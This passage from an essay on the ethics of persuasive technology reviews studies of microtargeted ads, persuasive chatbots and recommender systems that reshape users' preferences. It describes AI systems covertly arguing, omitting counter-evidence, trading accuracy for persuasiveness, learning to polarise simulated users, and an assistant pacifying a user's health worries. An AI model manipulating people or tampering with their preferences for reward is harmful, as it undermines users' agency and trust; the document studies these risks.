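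Two other experiments come close to the concealment test. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed real political advertisements from Facebook to British people with very high or very low openness. A language model had scored the text of each advertisement for its appeal to open or less open people. Each participant saw five advertisements that didn't match their openness, five that did, and five that matched but came with a warning. In the later studies, the warning said the advertisement seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to them, probably as a result of psychological microtargeting.

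In three studies with 1,767 participants in total, people rated the matching advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive on a five-point scale. The warning lowered those ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points, which the researchers consider negligible.

Benn and Lazar thought that a person who knew a company was using her persuasion profile would very likely refuse on that basis alone. These participants did not react that way. But they knew that the researchers were relying on questionnaires the participants had filled in themselves, and Carrella and colleagues suggest that people might object more to a profile inferred without their knowledge. Some participants may have read the warning as a recommendation. The studies also measured how persuasive participants said the advertisements were, not how they voted.

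That last distinction mattered in a small experiment from November 2026. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets and had each talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. The participants didn't know this during the first two conversations. The experimenter then told them, and they had two more.

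While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had their bodily data. After the sensing was disclosed, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, so by this measure the influence failed the concealment test badly. But across all the conversations, people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with sensing and 26% of those without, and there was no clear sign that disclosure reduced this difference. People who know about a technique may think less of the persuader and still be influenced nearly as much.

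With 24 participants, the study may also have been too small to detect a real drop. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or boredom could explain the lower ratings. It is also uncertain whether the bodily data made the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers removed the instructions about tone whenever they removed the data, and the chatbot asked fewer questions when it had both, so a more assertive manner might account for some of the effect.

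### The case that targeted advertising does little

White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, argues against the claim that targeting takes control of its users. He draws on a 2020 book by Tim Hwang, who thinks that most targeted advertising doesn't work. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are fraudulent or accidental. In a 2009 study, 8% of users made 85% of the clicks, and White adds that most clicks come from loyal customers who would probably have bought the product anyway. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people aged 20 to 40. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44% of the people who saw them clicked, but now less than 1% do.

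Most of this evidence is about clicks, which are a poor measure of influence. Loyal customers who click are "sure things" with an uplift close to zero, so their clicks make advertising look more effective than it is. Clicks can also miss an effect. In the beauty campaign, matching led more women to buy something but made no difference to how many clicked. The fall since 1994 is weak evidence about targeting, since people may have got used to banners. The 2013 study is better evidence because it tested for an effect on customers.

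Research on political advertising suggests that personal detail adds less than people fear. MIT Sloan describes an experiment by Adam Berinsky, David Rand and colleagues in which targeted messages did better than other strategies, but messages tailored to several traits did no better than messages tailored to one. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reanalysed data on personalised political advertisements and concluded that the differences between advertisements are typically far larger than the differences between personalised and generic versions. If so, a campaign should spend its money on finding the best message for everyone. This somewhat eases the worry about profiling, but it does not address the objection to choosing messages purely for effect.

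The sceptics seem right that nobody has shown that targeting comes close to controlling people's behaviour. Susser and Grimaldi reply that serious critics never claimed it does, and that many ethical questions don't depend on whether the technology works. A failed attempt to influence someone can still involve spying on them. But if the complaint is that targeting interferes with how people decide, the size of the effect surely matters, and it is usually tiny for a single advertisement shown to a single person.

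### Small chances and large crowds

Messages that change very few people's behaviour can still decide a close election. If a campaign's messages raise by half a percentage point the chance that each of a million people will vote for its candidate, she gets about 5,000 extra votes. She gains 5,000 on her rival if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home, and 10,000 if they would have voted for the rival, because the rival also loses their votes.

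Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for interventions that have a low chance of changing what any particular person does but a considerable effect on the group. They think the method takes advantage of people's inability to coordinate. For example, choosing a product with an Amazon Prime badge may suit each shopper, but together those choices help Amazon drive out its competitors. In their view, the main danger is that a few people gain a great deal of influence over whole populations, which raises the question of what entitles them to it. They also worry about trust, because people tend to think that targeting works on others and not on themselves, and it is hard to debate in good faith with fellow citizens you believe somebody else is steering.

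The size of such effects in practice is uncertain. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used a simulation to estimate that tailoring political advertisements to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they counted anyone who rated the advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale as persuaded, and it takes much less for someone to find an advertisement persuasive than to change their vote.

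Benn and Lazar argue that even the 5,000 people whose votes changed have not suffered a grave wrong, because the campaign had so little chance of succeeding with any one of them. They grant that a manipulated person loses the same amount of autonomy whatever the odds, but they think an attempt with a slim chance of success shows less disrespect than one that is bound to work.

Benn and Lazar defend this by asking what would follow if the odds made no difference. Suppose one person falls for a manipulation that was almost certain to work, and another falls for one that had only a slim chance. The same slim-chance attempt fails on two dozen other people. If manipulating someone is wrong, trying to is usually wrong too, and they think a slim-chance attempt that fails cannot be much less wrong than one that succeeds. So if the slim-chance success were as bad as the near-certain one, each of the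 two dozen people who were never influenced would have a complaint almost as serious as the first victim's. That is absurd, so the slim-chance success must be less bad.

The argument is weak where it claims that a failed attempt at manipulation cannot be much less wrong than a successful one. By Benn and Lazar's own account, the person who fell for the attempt, which had only a slim chance of success, lost some of her autonomy, and the two dozen others lost none. If losing autonomy is a large part of what is wrong with manipulation, her complaint could be much stronger than theirs. We could then say that every one of these attempts was a minor wrong except the one that worked.

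It is also doubtful that having a low chance of influencing each person shows respect for them. We forgive a careful driver for the small risk of hurting somebody on every trip because she is trying to avoid it. A fraudster who sends a million emails also has a small chance of fooling any one recipient, but he hopes to succeed every time and would improve his odds if he knew how. A company that targets people by uplift is working to improve its odds. A more accurate model lets it contact fewer people, with a higher chance of influencing each one. In the earlier example, the second user's uplift was 10 points, which is far from negligible.

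Benn and Lazar's argument is most convincing for a single advertisement that somebody scrolls past, and less so for a service that people use every day. Suppose a well-timed prompt raises the chance that the bedtime app's user puts her phone down by five percentage points, compared with a prompt at a random minute. The timing will probably make no difference on any one night, but over 300 nights it will change about 15 of them if the effect doesn't fade. Benn and Lazar warn that seeing the same advertisement repeatedly isn't like rolling a die until a six comes up, because someone who ignored it yesterday will probably ignore it today. This lowers the chance that the timing ever works on a given person, but the average number of changed nights is still 15. If some users never respond to the timing, others must be going to bed at the company's chosen minute much more often than that.

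## Persuasion by argument and evidence

Suppose the makers of the bedtime app stop timing their prompts and add a chatbot instead. At 10:50 a user types that she is going to watch one more episode. The chatbot answers that the episode lasts 52 minutes, that her alarm will ring at 6:15, and that on Monday she complained of nearly falling asleep at the wheel. All of this is true and relevant, and she goes to bed.

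The company now gives people reasons, as critics of secret timing and streak messages wanted. Medical ethicists often define persuasion this way. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* quotes a textbook by Beauchamp and Childress, in which a persuaded person comes to believe something "through the merit of reasons another person advances". If the user was persuaded in this sense, it is hard to see how the chatbot could have violated her agency. But true statements can also change minds in other ways. The chatbot may have left out something she would have wanted to know, or made so many points that she gave up weighing them.

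### The 1999 principles and their golden rule

In 1999 Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed eight principles for designers of persuasive technology. Three concern motives and outcomes. Designers must not have a motive or intend an outcome that we would condemn if a person did the persuading without the technology, and they are responsible for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted. Two more principles protect users' privacy.

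The other three matter most for a chatbot that argues. It must not misinform people. Its creators should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Under the "golden" principle, they should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

The bedtime chatbot passes easily because it says nothing false, its purpose is obvious, and the company's staff would presumably be glad if someone persuaded them to go to bed on time.

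However, a much more worrying chatbot could also pass these tests. The disclosure rule has an exception for cases where people would resist if they knew, and those are the cases critics of hidden influence object to most. The golden rule depends heavily on what the creators already believe. If the staff of a chatbot company sincerely support a political cause, they would happily consent to being persuaded of it. A harder test would be whether they would let a rival use the same methods on them for the opposite cause. The ban on misinformation covers false statements but not omissions, so a company could follow it while telling people only one side.

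### A machine that can answer back

The philosopher Andreas Spahn starts from discourse ethics, a theory associated with Jürgen Habermas that judges attempts to change people's minds by the standards of a free discussion among equals. Spahn (2011) admits in *Moralische Maschinen?* that an ethics built on rational argument seems at first hard to reconcile with persuasive technology. Most such technology offers no arguments. For example, a driver can't ask a blinking seat-belt light why he should buckle up.

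Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, call communication asymmetrical when it leaves no room for reply or criticism. A road sign is asymmetrical but harmless, because it only informs people. But they think asymmetrical communication that aims to change someone's behaviour treats that person as an instrument, because her agreement makes no difference to the persuader. In symmetrical communication, each side can evaluate and answer the other's reasons, and either may change its mind.

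They therefore wanted machines that users could tell their values to and that would adapt to them. One advantage is that the user could test whether the machine deserved her trust, much as we test people by telling them what matters to us and seeing whether they take it into account. With the bedtime chatbot, a user can say that she works nights this week, or that the last episode before bed is her only hour with her husband, and see whether the advice changes.

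A chatbot can still fall short of symmetry if its instructions fix the conclusion in advance. It may concede a point politely and try another argument, but no argument of hers will ever move it. This is easy to miss, because chatbots invite people to experience their output as if it came from an agent with intentions and understanding, as *The Ethics of Generative AI* points out. The user may think that she is in a discussion when she is really listening to an advocate. (Human advocates do this too, but we usually know who they are.)

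Spahn proposes that persuasion should be true, open and aimed at making itself unnecessary. A competent chatbot can be truthful, and the company can be open by saying what it instructed the chatbot to achieve. But a company that measured success by subscription renewals would have a reason not to make the persuasion unnecessary, because many users would cancel if the bedtime chatbot taught them to stop watching on their own.

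The third demand seems too strict as a general rule, though. Someone who takes heart medication might want a reminder every evening for the rest of her life, and nothing is wrong with a machine that keeps providing it. The demand makes more sense where the persuader claims to be helping someone form a habit or understand a subject. It doesn't apply very naturally to a single conversation about politics, because the conversation ends anyway.

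### Rational manipulation

Suppose a user asks the bedtime chatbot whether eight hours of sleep is better than six. The chatbot has good evidence that it is. It also has access to studies in which people who sleep more than nine hours die earlier on average, probably because illness makes people sleep longer. The company worries that a tired user will read "long sleepers die younger" and start another episode, so it instructs the chatbot never to mention the studies.

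Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. He defines it by five conditions:

1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of some claim.
2. The speaker believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. The speaker knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. The speaker deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener into rejecting the claim.
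5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

In Breakey's example, Anna is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make him wary of her pro-choice position. She doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion from them. Everything she does tell him is accurate, and she believes a fully informed person would agree with her.

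Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob in three ways. First, he has not consented to her strategy. He presumably wants to consider everything he would find relevant before deciding, and her case is more convincing because it seems complete. Second, she disrespects him as a thinker. She has decided that he would reason badly about the facts, so she does that part of the reasoning for him without his knowledge, when she could have given him the facts and argued about what they show. Third, she interferes with his control over his own life, because later choices based on the resulting belief are less fully his.

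Persuading Bob this way also has a practical drawback. He has never heard the best objection to his new belief, so if he comes across the facts next month, he may abandon the belief and stop trusting Anna.

One reply is that true beliefs matter more than Bob's feelings about how he got them. Breakey discusses a version of this reply from the philosopher Stephen John, who thinks scientists sometimes have good reason to hide how science works. The public has an idealised picture of science, so when people learn about normal practices such as excluding some data, they may wrongly doubt that the climate is warming. Breakey accepts that a rare emergency might justify manipulation. But he argues that hiding the practices treats people's beliefs as instruments and may even strengthen the idealised picture that leads to such doubts.

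### Selection and the appearance of completeness

The obvious difficulty is that every argument leaves out some relevant facts, and a chatbot that tried to include them all would be useless. Breakey agrees that it isn't rational manipulation to put the strongest points first, or to leave out weaker ones for lack of time. It also isn't manipulation when the listener should expect to hear only one side. For example, jurors know that rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers know that a salesman is trying to sell them something.

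Two chatbots could give a user exactly the same answer, one leaving out studies to be brief and the other leaving them out because its company feared them. Only the second answer wrongs her, even though she reads the same words. If she then asked for the best evidence on the other side, the first chatbot would give it to her, but the second would change the subject or say there was little to report.

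Chatbots also have less excuse than people for giving only one side of an argument. Breakey says that limited time becomes a weaker excuse in long or repeated discussions. A chatbot doesn't get tired or have to leave, so if it has made thirty points in favour of something and none against, lack of time can't be the reason.

Selecting which evidence to present therefore doesn't seem to wrong the listener unless the speaker appears to be giving a fair account. In that case, the omission leaves her with a false belief about the account she is getting, which is enough to count as deceit even on a fairly narrow definition. A chatbot that did this would no longer be well designed, so rational manipulation is not really an example of a wrong that can occur without deception.

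Breakey might resist this conclusion, because his second complaint, about disrespect, doesn't depend entirely on secrecy. Suppose the chatbot said, "I'm leaving out some studies because people tend to misread them." The user could look them up, so she would still be in charge of what she believed, but she might reasonably find the remark insulting. Breakey says that influence outside his five conditions may be wrong for similar reasons. But this insult is surely a much smaller wrong than secretly leaving the studies out, and the user can respond to it.

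In practice, the difficulty is that two parties can have different expectations of the same conversation. Breakey mentions a friend who sells cars. You might expect frank advice from him as a friend, while he assumes you know he is at work. A general-purpose chatbot is in a similar position if it helps someone with her tax return in the morning and argues for a tax policy in the afternoon, on instructions she has never seen.

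### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on how much conversations with chatbots change people's minds, and why. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

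The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some of the more psychological strategies did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the models information about the person added less than half a point on average, which is consistent with the modest effects of personal tailoring in advertising.

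People changed their minds when a chatbot gave them information, and tailoring its messages to them made it hardly more persuasive. But a check of 466,769 of the models' factual claims showed that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate.

One of these methods clearly chooses arguments for their effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of the open-source models by 2.3 points. Klenk would call such a reply manipulative even when it is a sound argument. The fall in accuracy should also worry people who reject his view, because it suggests persuaders who select for effect may not keep producing good arguments.

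A company could filter out false replies and then choose the most persuasive of the rest. This would remove misinformation but not one-sidedness, because a reply that mentions the best counterargument will probably score lower on persuasiveness than one that leaves it out.

Training also affects persuasiveness more than size does. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in the company's later training were 3.5 points apart in a direct comparison, slightly more than the gain the researchers estimated from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer could therefore make a chatbot much more persuasive in an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to.

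The evidence is less clear on how much the conversation itself contributes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, but Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that interaction had much more effect than one generic message. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Conversations of about six minutes moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points on a hundred-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

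### Against debaters and canvassers

A better comparison for a skilled arguer is another skilled arguer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In the experiments on attitudes, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after a text conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

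The researchers tried hard to give the human debaters a chance of winning. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
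| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 humans in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

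The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

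True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander worried in 1999 that people lack an instinct for detecting dishonesty in machines, and in these conversations people seem to have lacked it with humans as well.

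In the final study, people talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by 7.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, the researchers offered people a new bonus after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation detectably changed how much they gave.

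### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments put people into a conversation about the issue, but a company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of secret influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building a chatbot and paying people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

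Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

People in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it persuaded them anyway. This result should weaken the belief, held by many people, that hidden influence is more powerful because its targets don't know to defend themselves. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a related finding from over 1,500 Americans. Labelling a message as the work of an AI or of a human expert made no difference to its persuasiveness, although the label identified only the writer and didn't disclose the writer's aim.

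The comparison does not test secrecy alone, however, because the covert group also heard much less about basic income. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. When it did come up, the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received a covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them its purpose.

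A smaller experiment in the same project was closer to what a company might do. The researchers asked users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some users it had secret instructions to give a favourable view, and for others it weighed the pros and cons. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert remarks, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

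This suggests that covert persuasion is weak when a chatbot has to introduce a subject, and stronger when the user has already raised it. Inserted arguments take up space and can look out of place. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But a chatbot that only leaves something out of an answer gives its user nothing to notice, so the experiment on basic income is weak evidence about the danger of such omissions.

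The size of a persuasive effect doesn't determine whether the influence is wrong. A good teacher may change a student's mind far more than a propagandist does, and nobody holds this against the teacher. If a company secretly told its chatbot to promote a policy, users who had come for help with a spreadsheet could object to the instruction even if it moved opinion by only one point, because the company would be pursuing its own purpose in a conversation they thought was meant to serve them. The size of the effect does matter for judging how much harm the company might do and how urgently somebody should stop it.

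Open argument worked better in this case, so a company's reason for hiding the instruction would be that users might leave if they knew about it. This differs from the reason that Susser and colleagues' account of hidden influence suggests, which is that persuaders hide their methods because the methods would otherwise fail. The company would still be open to a serious objection, because it would depend on users staying in a relationship that they would reject if they understood it.

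### Losing every argument

Suppose a chatbot is accurate, openly states its aim and gives the other side on request, and still wins nearly every argument. Some people will feel that such superiority itself threatens agency. Breakey writes that even if you reason much better than I do, this gives you no right to rule over my thoughts, because each person's reason is there to run that person's own life.

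Arguing with someone is different from ruling her. A patient who refuses surgery may change her mind when a surgeon explains the evidence. The surgeon knows far more than she does and has probably had this conversation many times. We would normally say that the patient exercised her agency by listening and reconsidering, and that she would have exercised it less well if she had ignored good reasons because they came from an expert. If having the advantage in an argument violated the other person's agency, people could keep their agency only by talking to those who knew no more than they did.

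This reply holds only if the better reasons moved her, and the experiments give some grounds for doubting that they did. Velez and colleagues' open chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. It lowered support for basic income by 0.42 standard deviations among supporters and raised it by 0.22 among opponents. The direction of the change depended on the chatbot's instructions, so its success in persuading someone was poor evidence that its position was correct.

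These people were not necessarily irrational. Someone who has heard only one side of the debate over basic income should probably become less sure after hearing a good case for the other. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found this pattern in conversations with an AI, which reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. It found no evidence that conversations designed to strengthen people's views did so. People may also listen to a machine with less hostility. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing view when they thought an AI had written the message.

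The weak role of accuracy is harder to explain away, because if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, people are not responding only to the merit of the reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people may treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. That shortcut is sensible among honest people who have to work to find each fact, but much less so with a machine that can produce 37 claims for either side in 15 minutes.

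A truthful chatbot would not exploit the shortcut to mislead anyone, but its user would still be relying on its honesty more than on her own judgement of the evidence. We rely on doctors and encyclopedias in the same way, so this reliance can't in itself violate agency. But she is then exercising her agency mainly when she decides whom to trust, and she needs some way to decide well, such as independent checks on the chatbot's accuracy.

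The other possible problem is speed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid replies may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. A one-sided book contains far more than 37 claims, but its reader can put it down for a week. However, the AI's effect on opinions kept at least as large a share of its original size over time as the human persuaders' effect did. This counts somewhat against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people, since beliefs that people have examined less thoroughly tend to fade faster.

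Even so, a designer worried about speed could easily have the chatbot make two or three points, link to the evidence and wait. By the researchers' figures, it would then be about as persuasive as a well-coached debating champion, which should be enough to persuade most people to go to bed. The company could also avoid asking for a commitment in the same conversation. The people who gave to Save the Children decided straight after a chat of about ten minutes. Asking them a week later whether they were still glad they had given would tell us more about their agency than the size of the donation does.

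## Systems that learn from choices and change them

When a chatbot argues for a policy, its user can usually tell which belief the argument is about, and she can answer back. A recommender is software that picks videos, songs, posts or other items for a person from a large collection. It can change her tastes without making an argument, just by what it shows her.

Most recommenders work in a loop. The software predicts how a user will respond to each item, shows her the items with the best predictions, records what she does, and uses that record to adjust its next predictions. Companies usually optimise the loop for engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicks, plays and minutes watched. In April 2023, for instance, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues,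 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

People come to like things partly by seeing and hearing them, so a recommender changes the tastes it measures. If tastes never changed, the loop would only make its estimates of them more accurate.

### A new taste in ten nights

Suppose the bedtime app adds a library of recordings to fall asleep to, and scores one point whenever a user plays its suggestion for at least ten minutes. One user plays the sound of rain on 60% of the nights the app suggests it, so it averages 0.6 points a night, and it doesn't change her tastes. The app could also suggest a detective serial. She has never cared for serials, so its expected score on the first night is only 0.5. But one episode gives her a taste for them, and from the second night the serial averages 0.9.

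X: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0

Y: 0.5 + (9 × 0.9) = 8.6

A short-sighted system compares only tonight's scores, so it picks the rain. Because the rain changes nothing, the system makes the same choice on the other nine nights. A far-sighted system compares the totals and picks the serial. Comparing totals for two nights would be enough, since the serial already leads by 1.4 to 1.2.

As with the streak message, nobody at the company has to intend this. An engineer who told the software to maximise plays over ten nights might see that goal as a way of caring about users beyond a single evening. The software doesn't need a concept of taste either, only records showing that people who heard the serial early played more recordings later. In Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024), Klenk worries that well-meaning people will manipulate others in this way without realising it.

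A short-sighted system can also end up choosing the serial by accident. If it sometimes plays a random recording to gather data, the user will eventually hear the serial, and after that the serial will outperform the rain on any single night.

The total of 8.6 doesn't show whether the change was good for her. She may have found a pleasure that will last for years, or she may now be unable to fall asleep without a cliffhanger.

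### User tampering

Engineers can build far-sighted recommenders with reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns which sequences bring the most reward over time. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, made up of states, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. For a recommender, the state is usually a record of what it has shown a user and what she clicked.

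Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that this record leaves out users' interests and opinions. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. To explain the difference, they add a variable for each user's hidden interests and opinions. Recommendations can change these, which affects later clicks, and the system is rewarded for clicks. The system can therefore get more reward by changing a user's opinions, even if no line of its program mentions opinions.

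They call this user tampering and define it in two stages. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can influence the hidden opinions and would expect more reward from doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences.

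Under this definition, the far-sighted bedtime recommender exploits tampering. If the serial had no effect on the user's taste, it would earn 0.5 every night, or 5.0 in all, and the system would choose the rain. The definition makes precise the idea that software can steer people without anyone intending it. But the word "tampering" suggests wrongdoing, which the definition doesn't establish. It would also cover a music service that played difficult jazz to a newcomer because jazz tends to grow on people.

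Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users. Their system recommended 30 articles to every user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. The researchers also built in an effect that some studies of social media have reported, in which people who see content from the other side become more attached to their own.

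The system learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session, it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave the centrist what he already liked, since it could not polarise him.

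The result shows that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect where one exists. It doesn't show how often this happens to real people, because the researchers built the effect in. The strategy did only about as well as a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with the best-performing source. This makes the finding more worrying in one way, since the system polarised people for almost no gain.

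### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

Politics is one case of a more general incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, observe that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, since there may be more content for them or people who hold them strongly may engage more. A system that optimizes for long-term results then has an incentive to move users towards those preferences.

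One study simulated users who interacted with a recommender for ten rounds, and it made users with certain preferences more predictable, and so easier to engage. It then judged the same recommendations by three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The study calls the change under the random recommender a "natural" shift. It also trained a far-sighted system with a penalty for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences.

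| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Short-sighted system | Far-sighted system | Far-sighted system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users' natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system scored highest on engagement, which companies normally measure, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by what users had wanted at the start. The penalty made that value positive and reduced engagement by about 30%.

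These users were simulated too, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on the incentive. More practically, they propose a way to check a recommender before its release. A company would train a model on records of past users to predict how preferences would shift under the new system, then look for shifts that seemed suspicious. On the simulated users, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true rules for how their preferences changed, though real people's preferences presumably change in more complicated ways.

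Using only short-sighted systems would not fully solve the problem. Even the short-sighted system influenced the simulated users somewhat, and such systems also ignore delayed harms. A misleading headline earns a click today but loses the reader's trust next month, and only a far-sighted system will take that loss into account. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

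### Which preferences should a system satisfy?

The 2024 paper is about what it would mean to give people what they want when the system affects what they want. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about health instead of encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

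The bedtime library example shows how much depends on the choice of standard. If we measure how much the user values a recording by how often she plays it, her totals for the ten nights are as follows.

| Whose preferences judge the ten nights | Rain | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Hers before the first night | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Hers on each night as it comes | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Hers after the last night | 6.0 | 9.0 |

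Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the reward function, which scores how good an outcome is, depend on the person's current state of mind. They compare eight standards for choosing among a person's possible reward functions and find a serious fault in each.

Judging a system by a user's initial preferences can lock people into views they would have outgrown, even though it seems respectful. A therapy chatbot that satisfied a patient's original preferences might encourage the unhealthy thoughts he came with. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention a user who becomes interested in politics on his own. Such a system would keep serving him based on an outdated profile. The standard also doesn't reliably protect people from being changed. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system that served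 his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

If a system scores each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment, it can sometimes get a higher total by overriding the person's preferences at the start. For example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one has a value of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. Over *n* rounds the total is −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is better than leaving him alone when *n* is more than two. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If a person's average reward after the change is higher than the best she could get without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change her.

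Judging by final preferences is more permissive still, because it ignores everyone the person was on the way. Alice's assistant passes easily.

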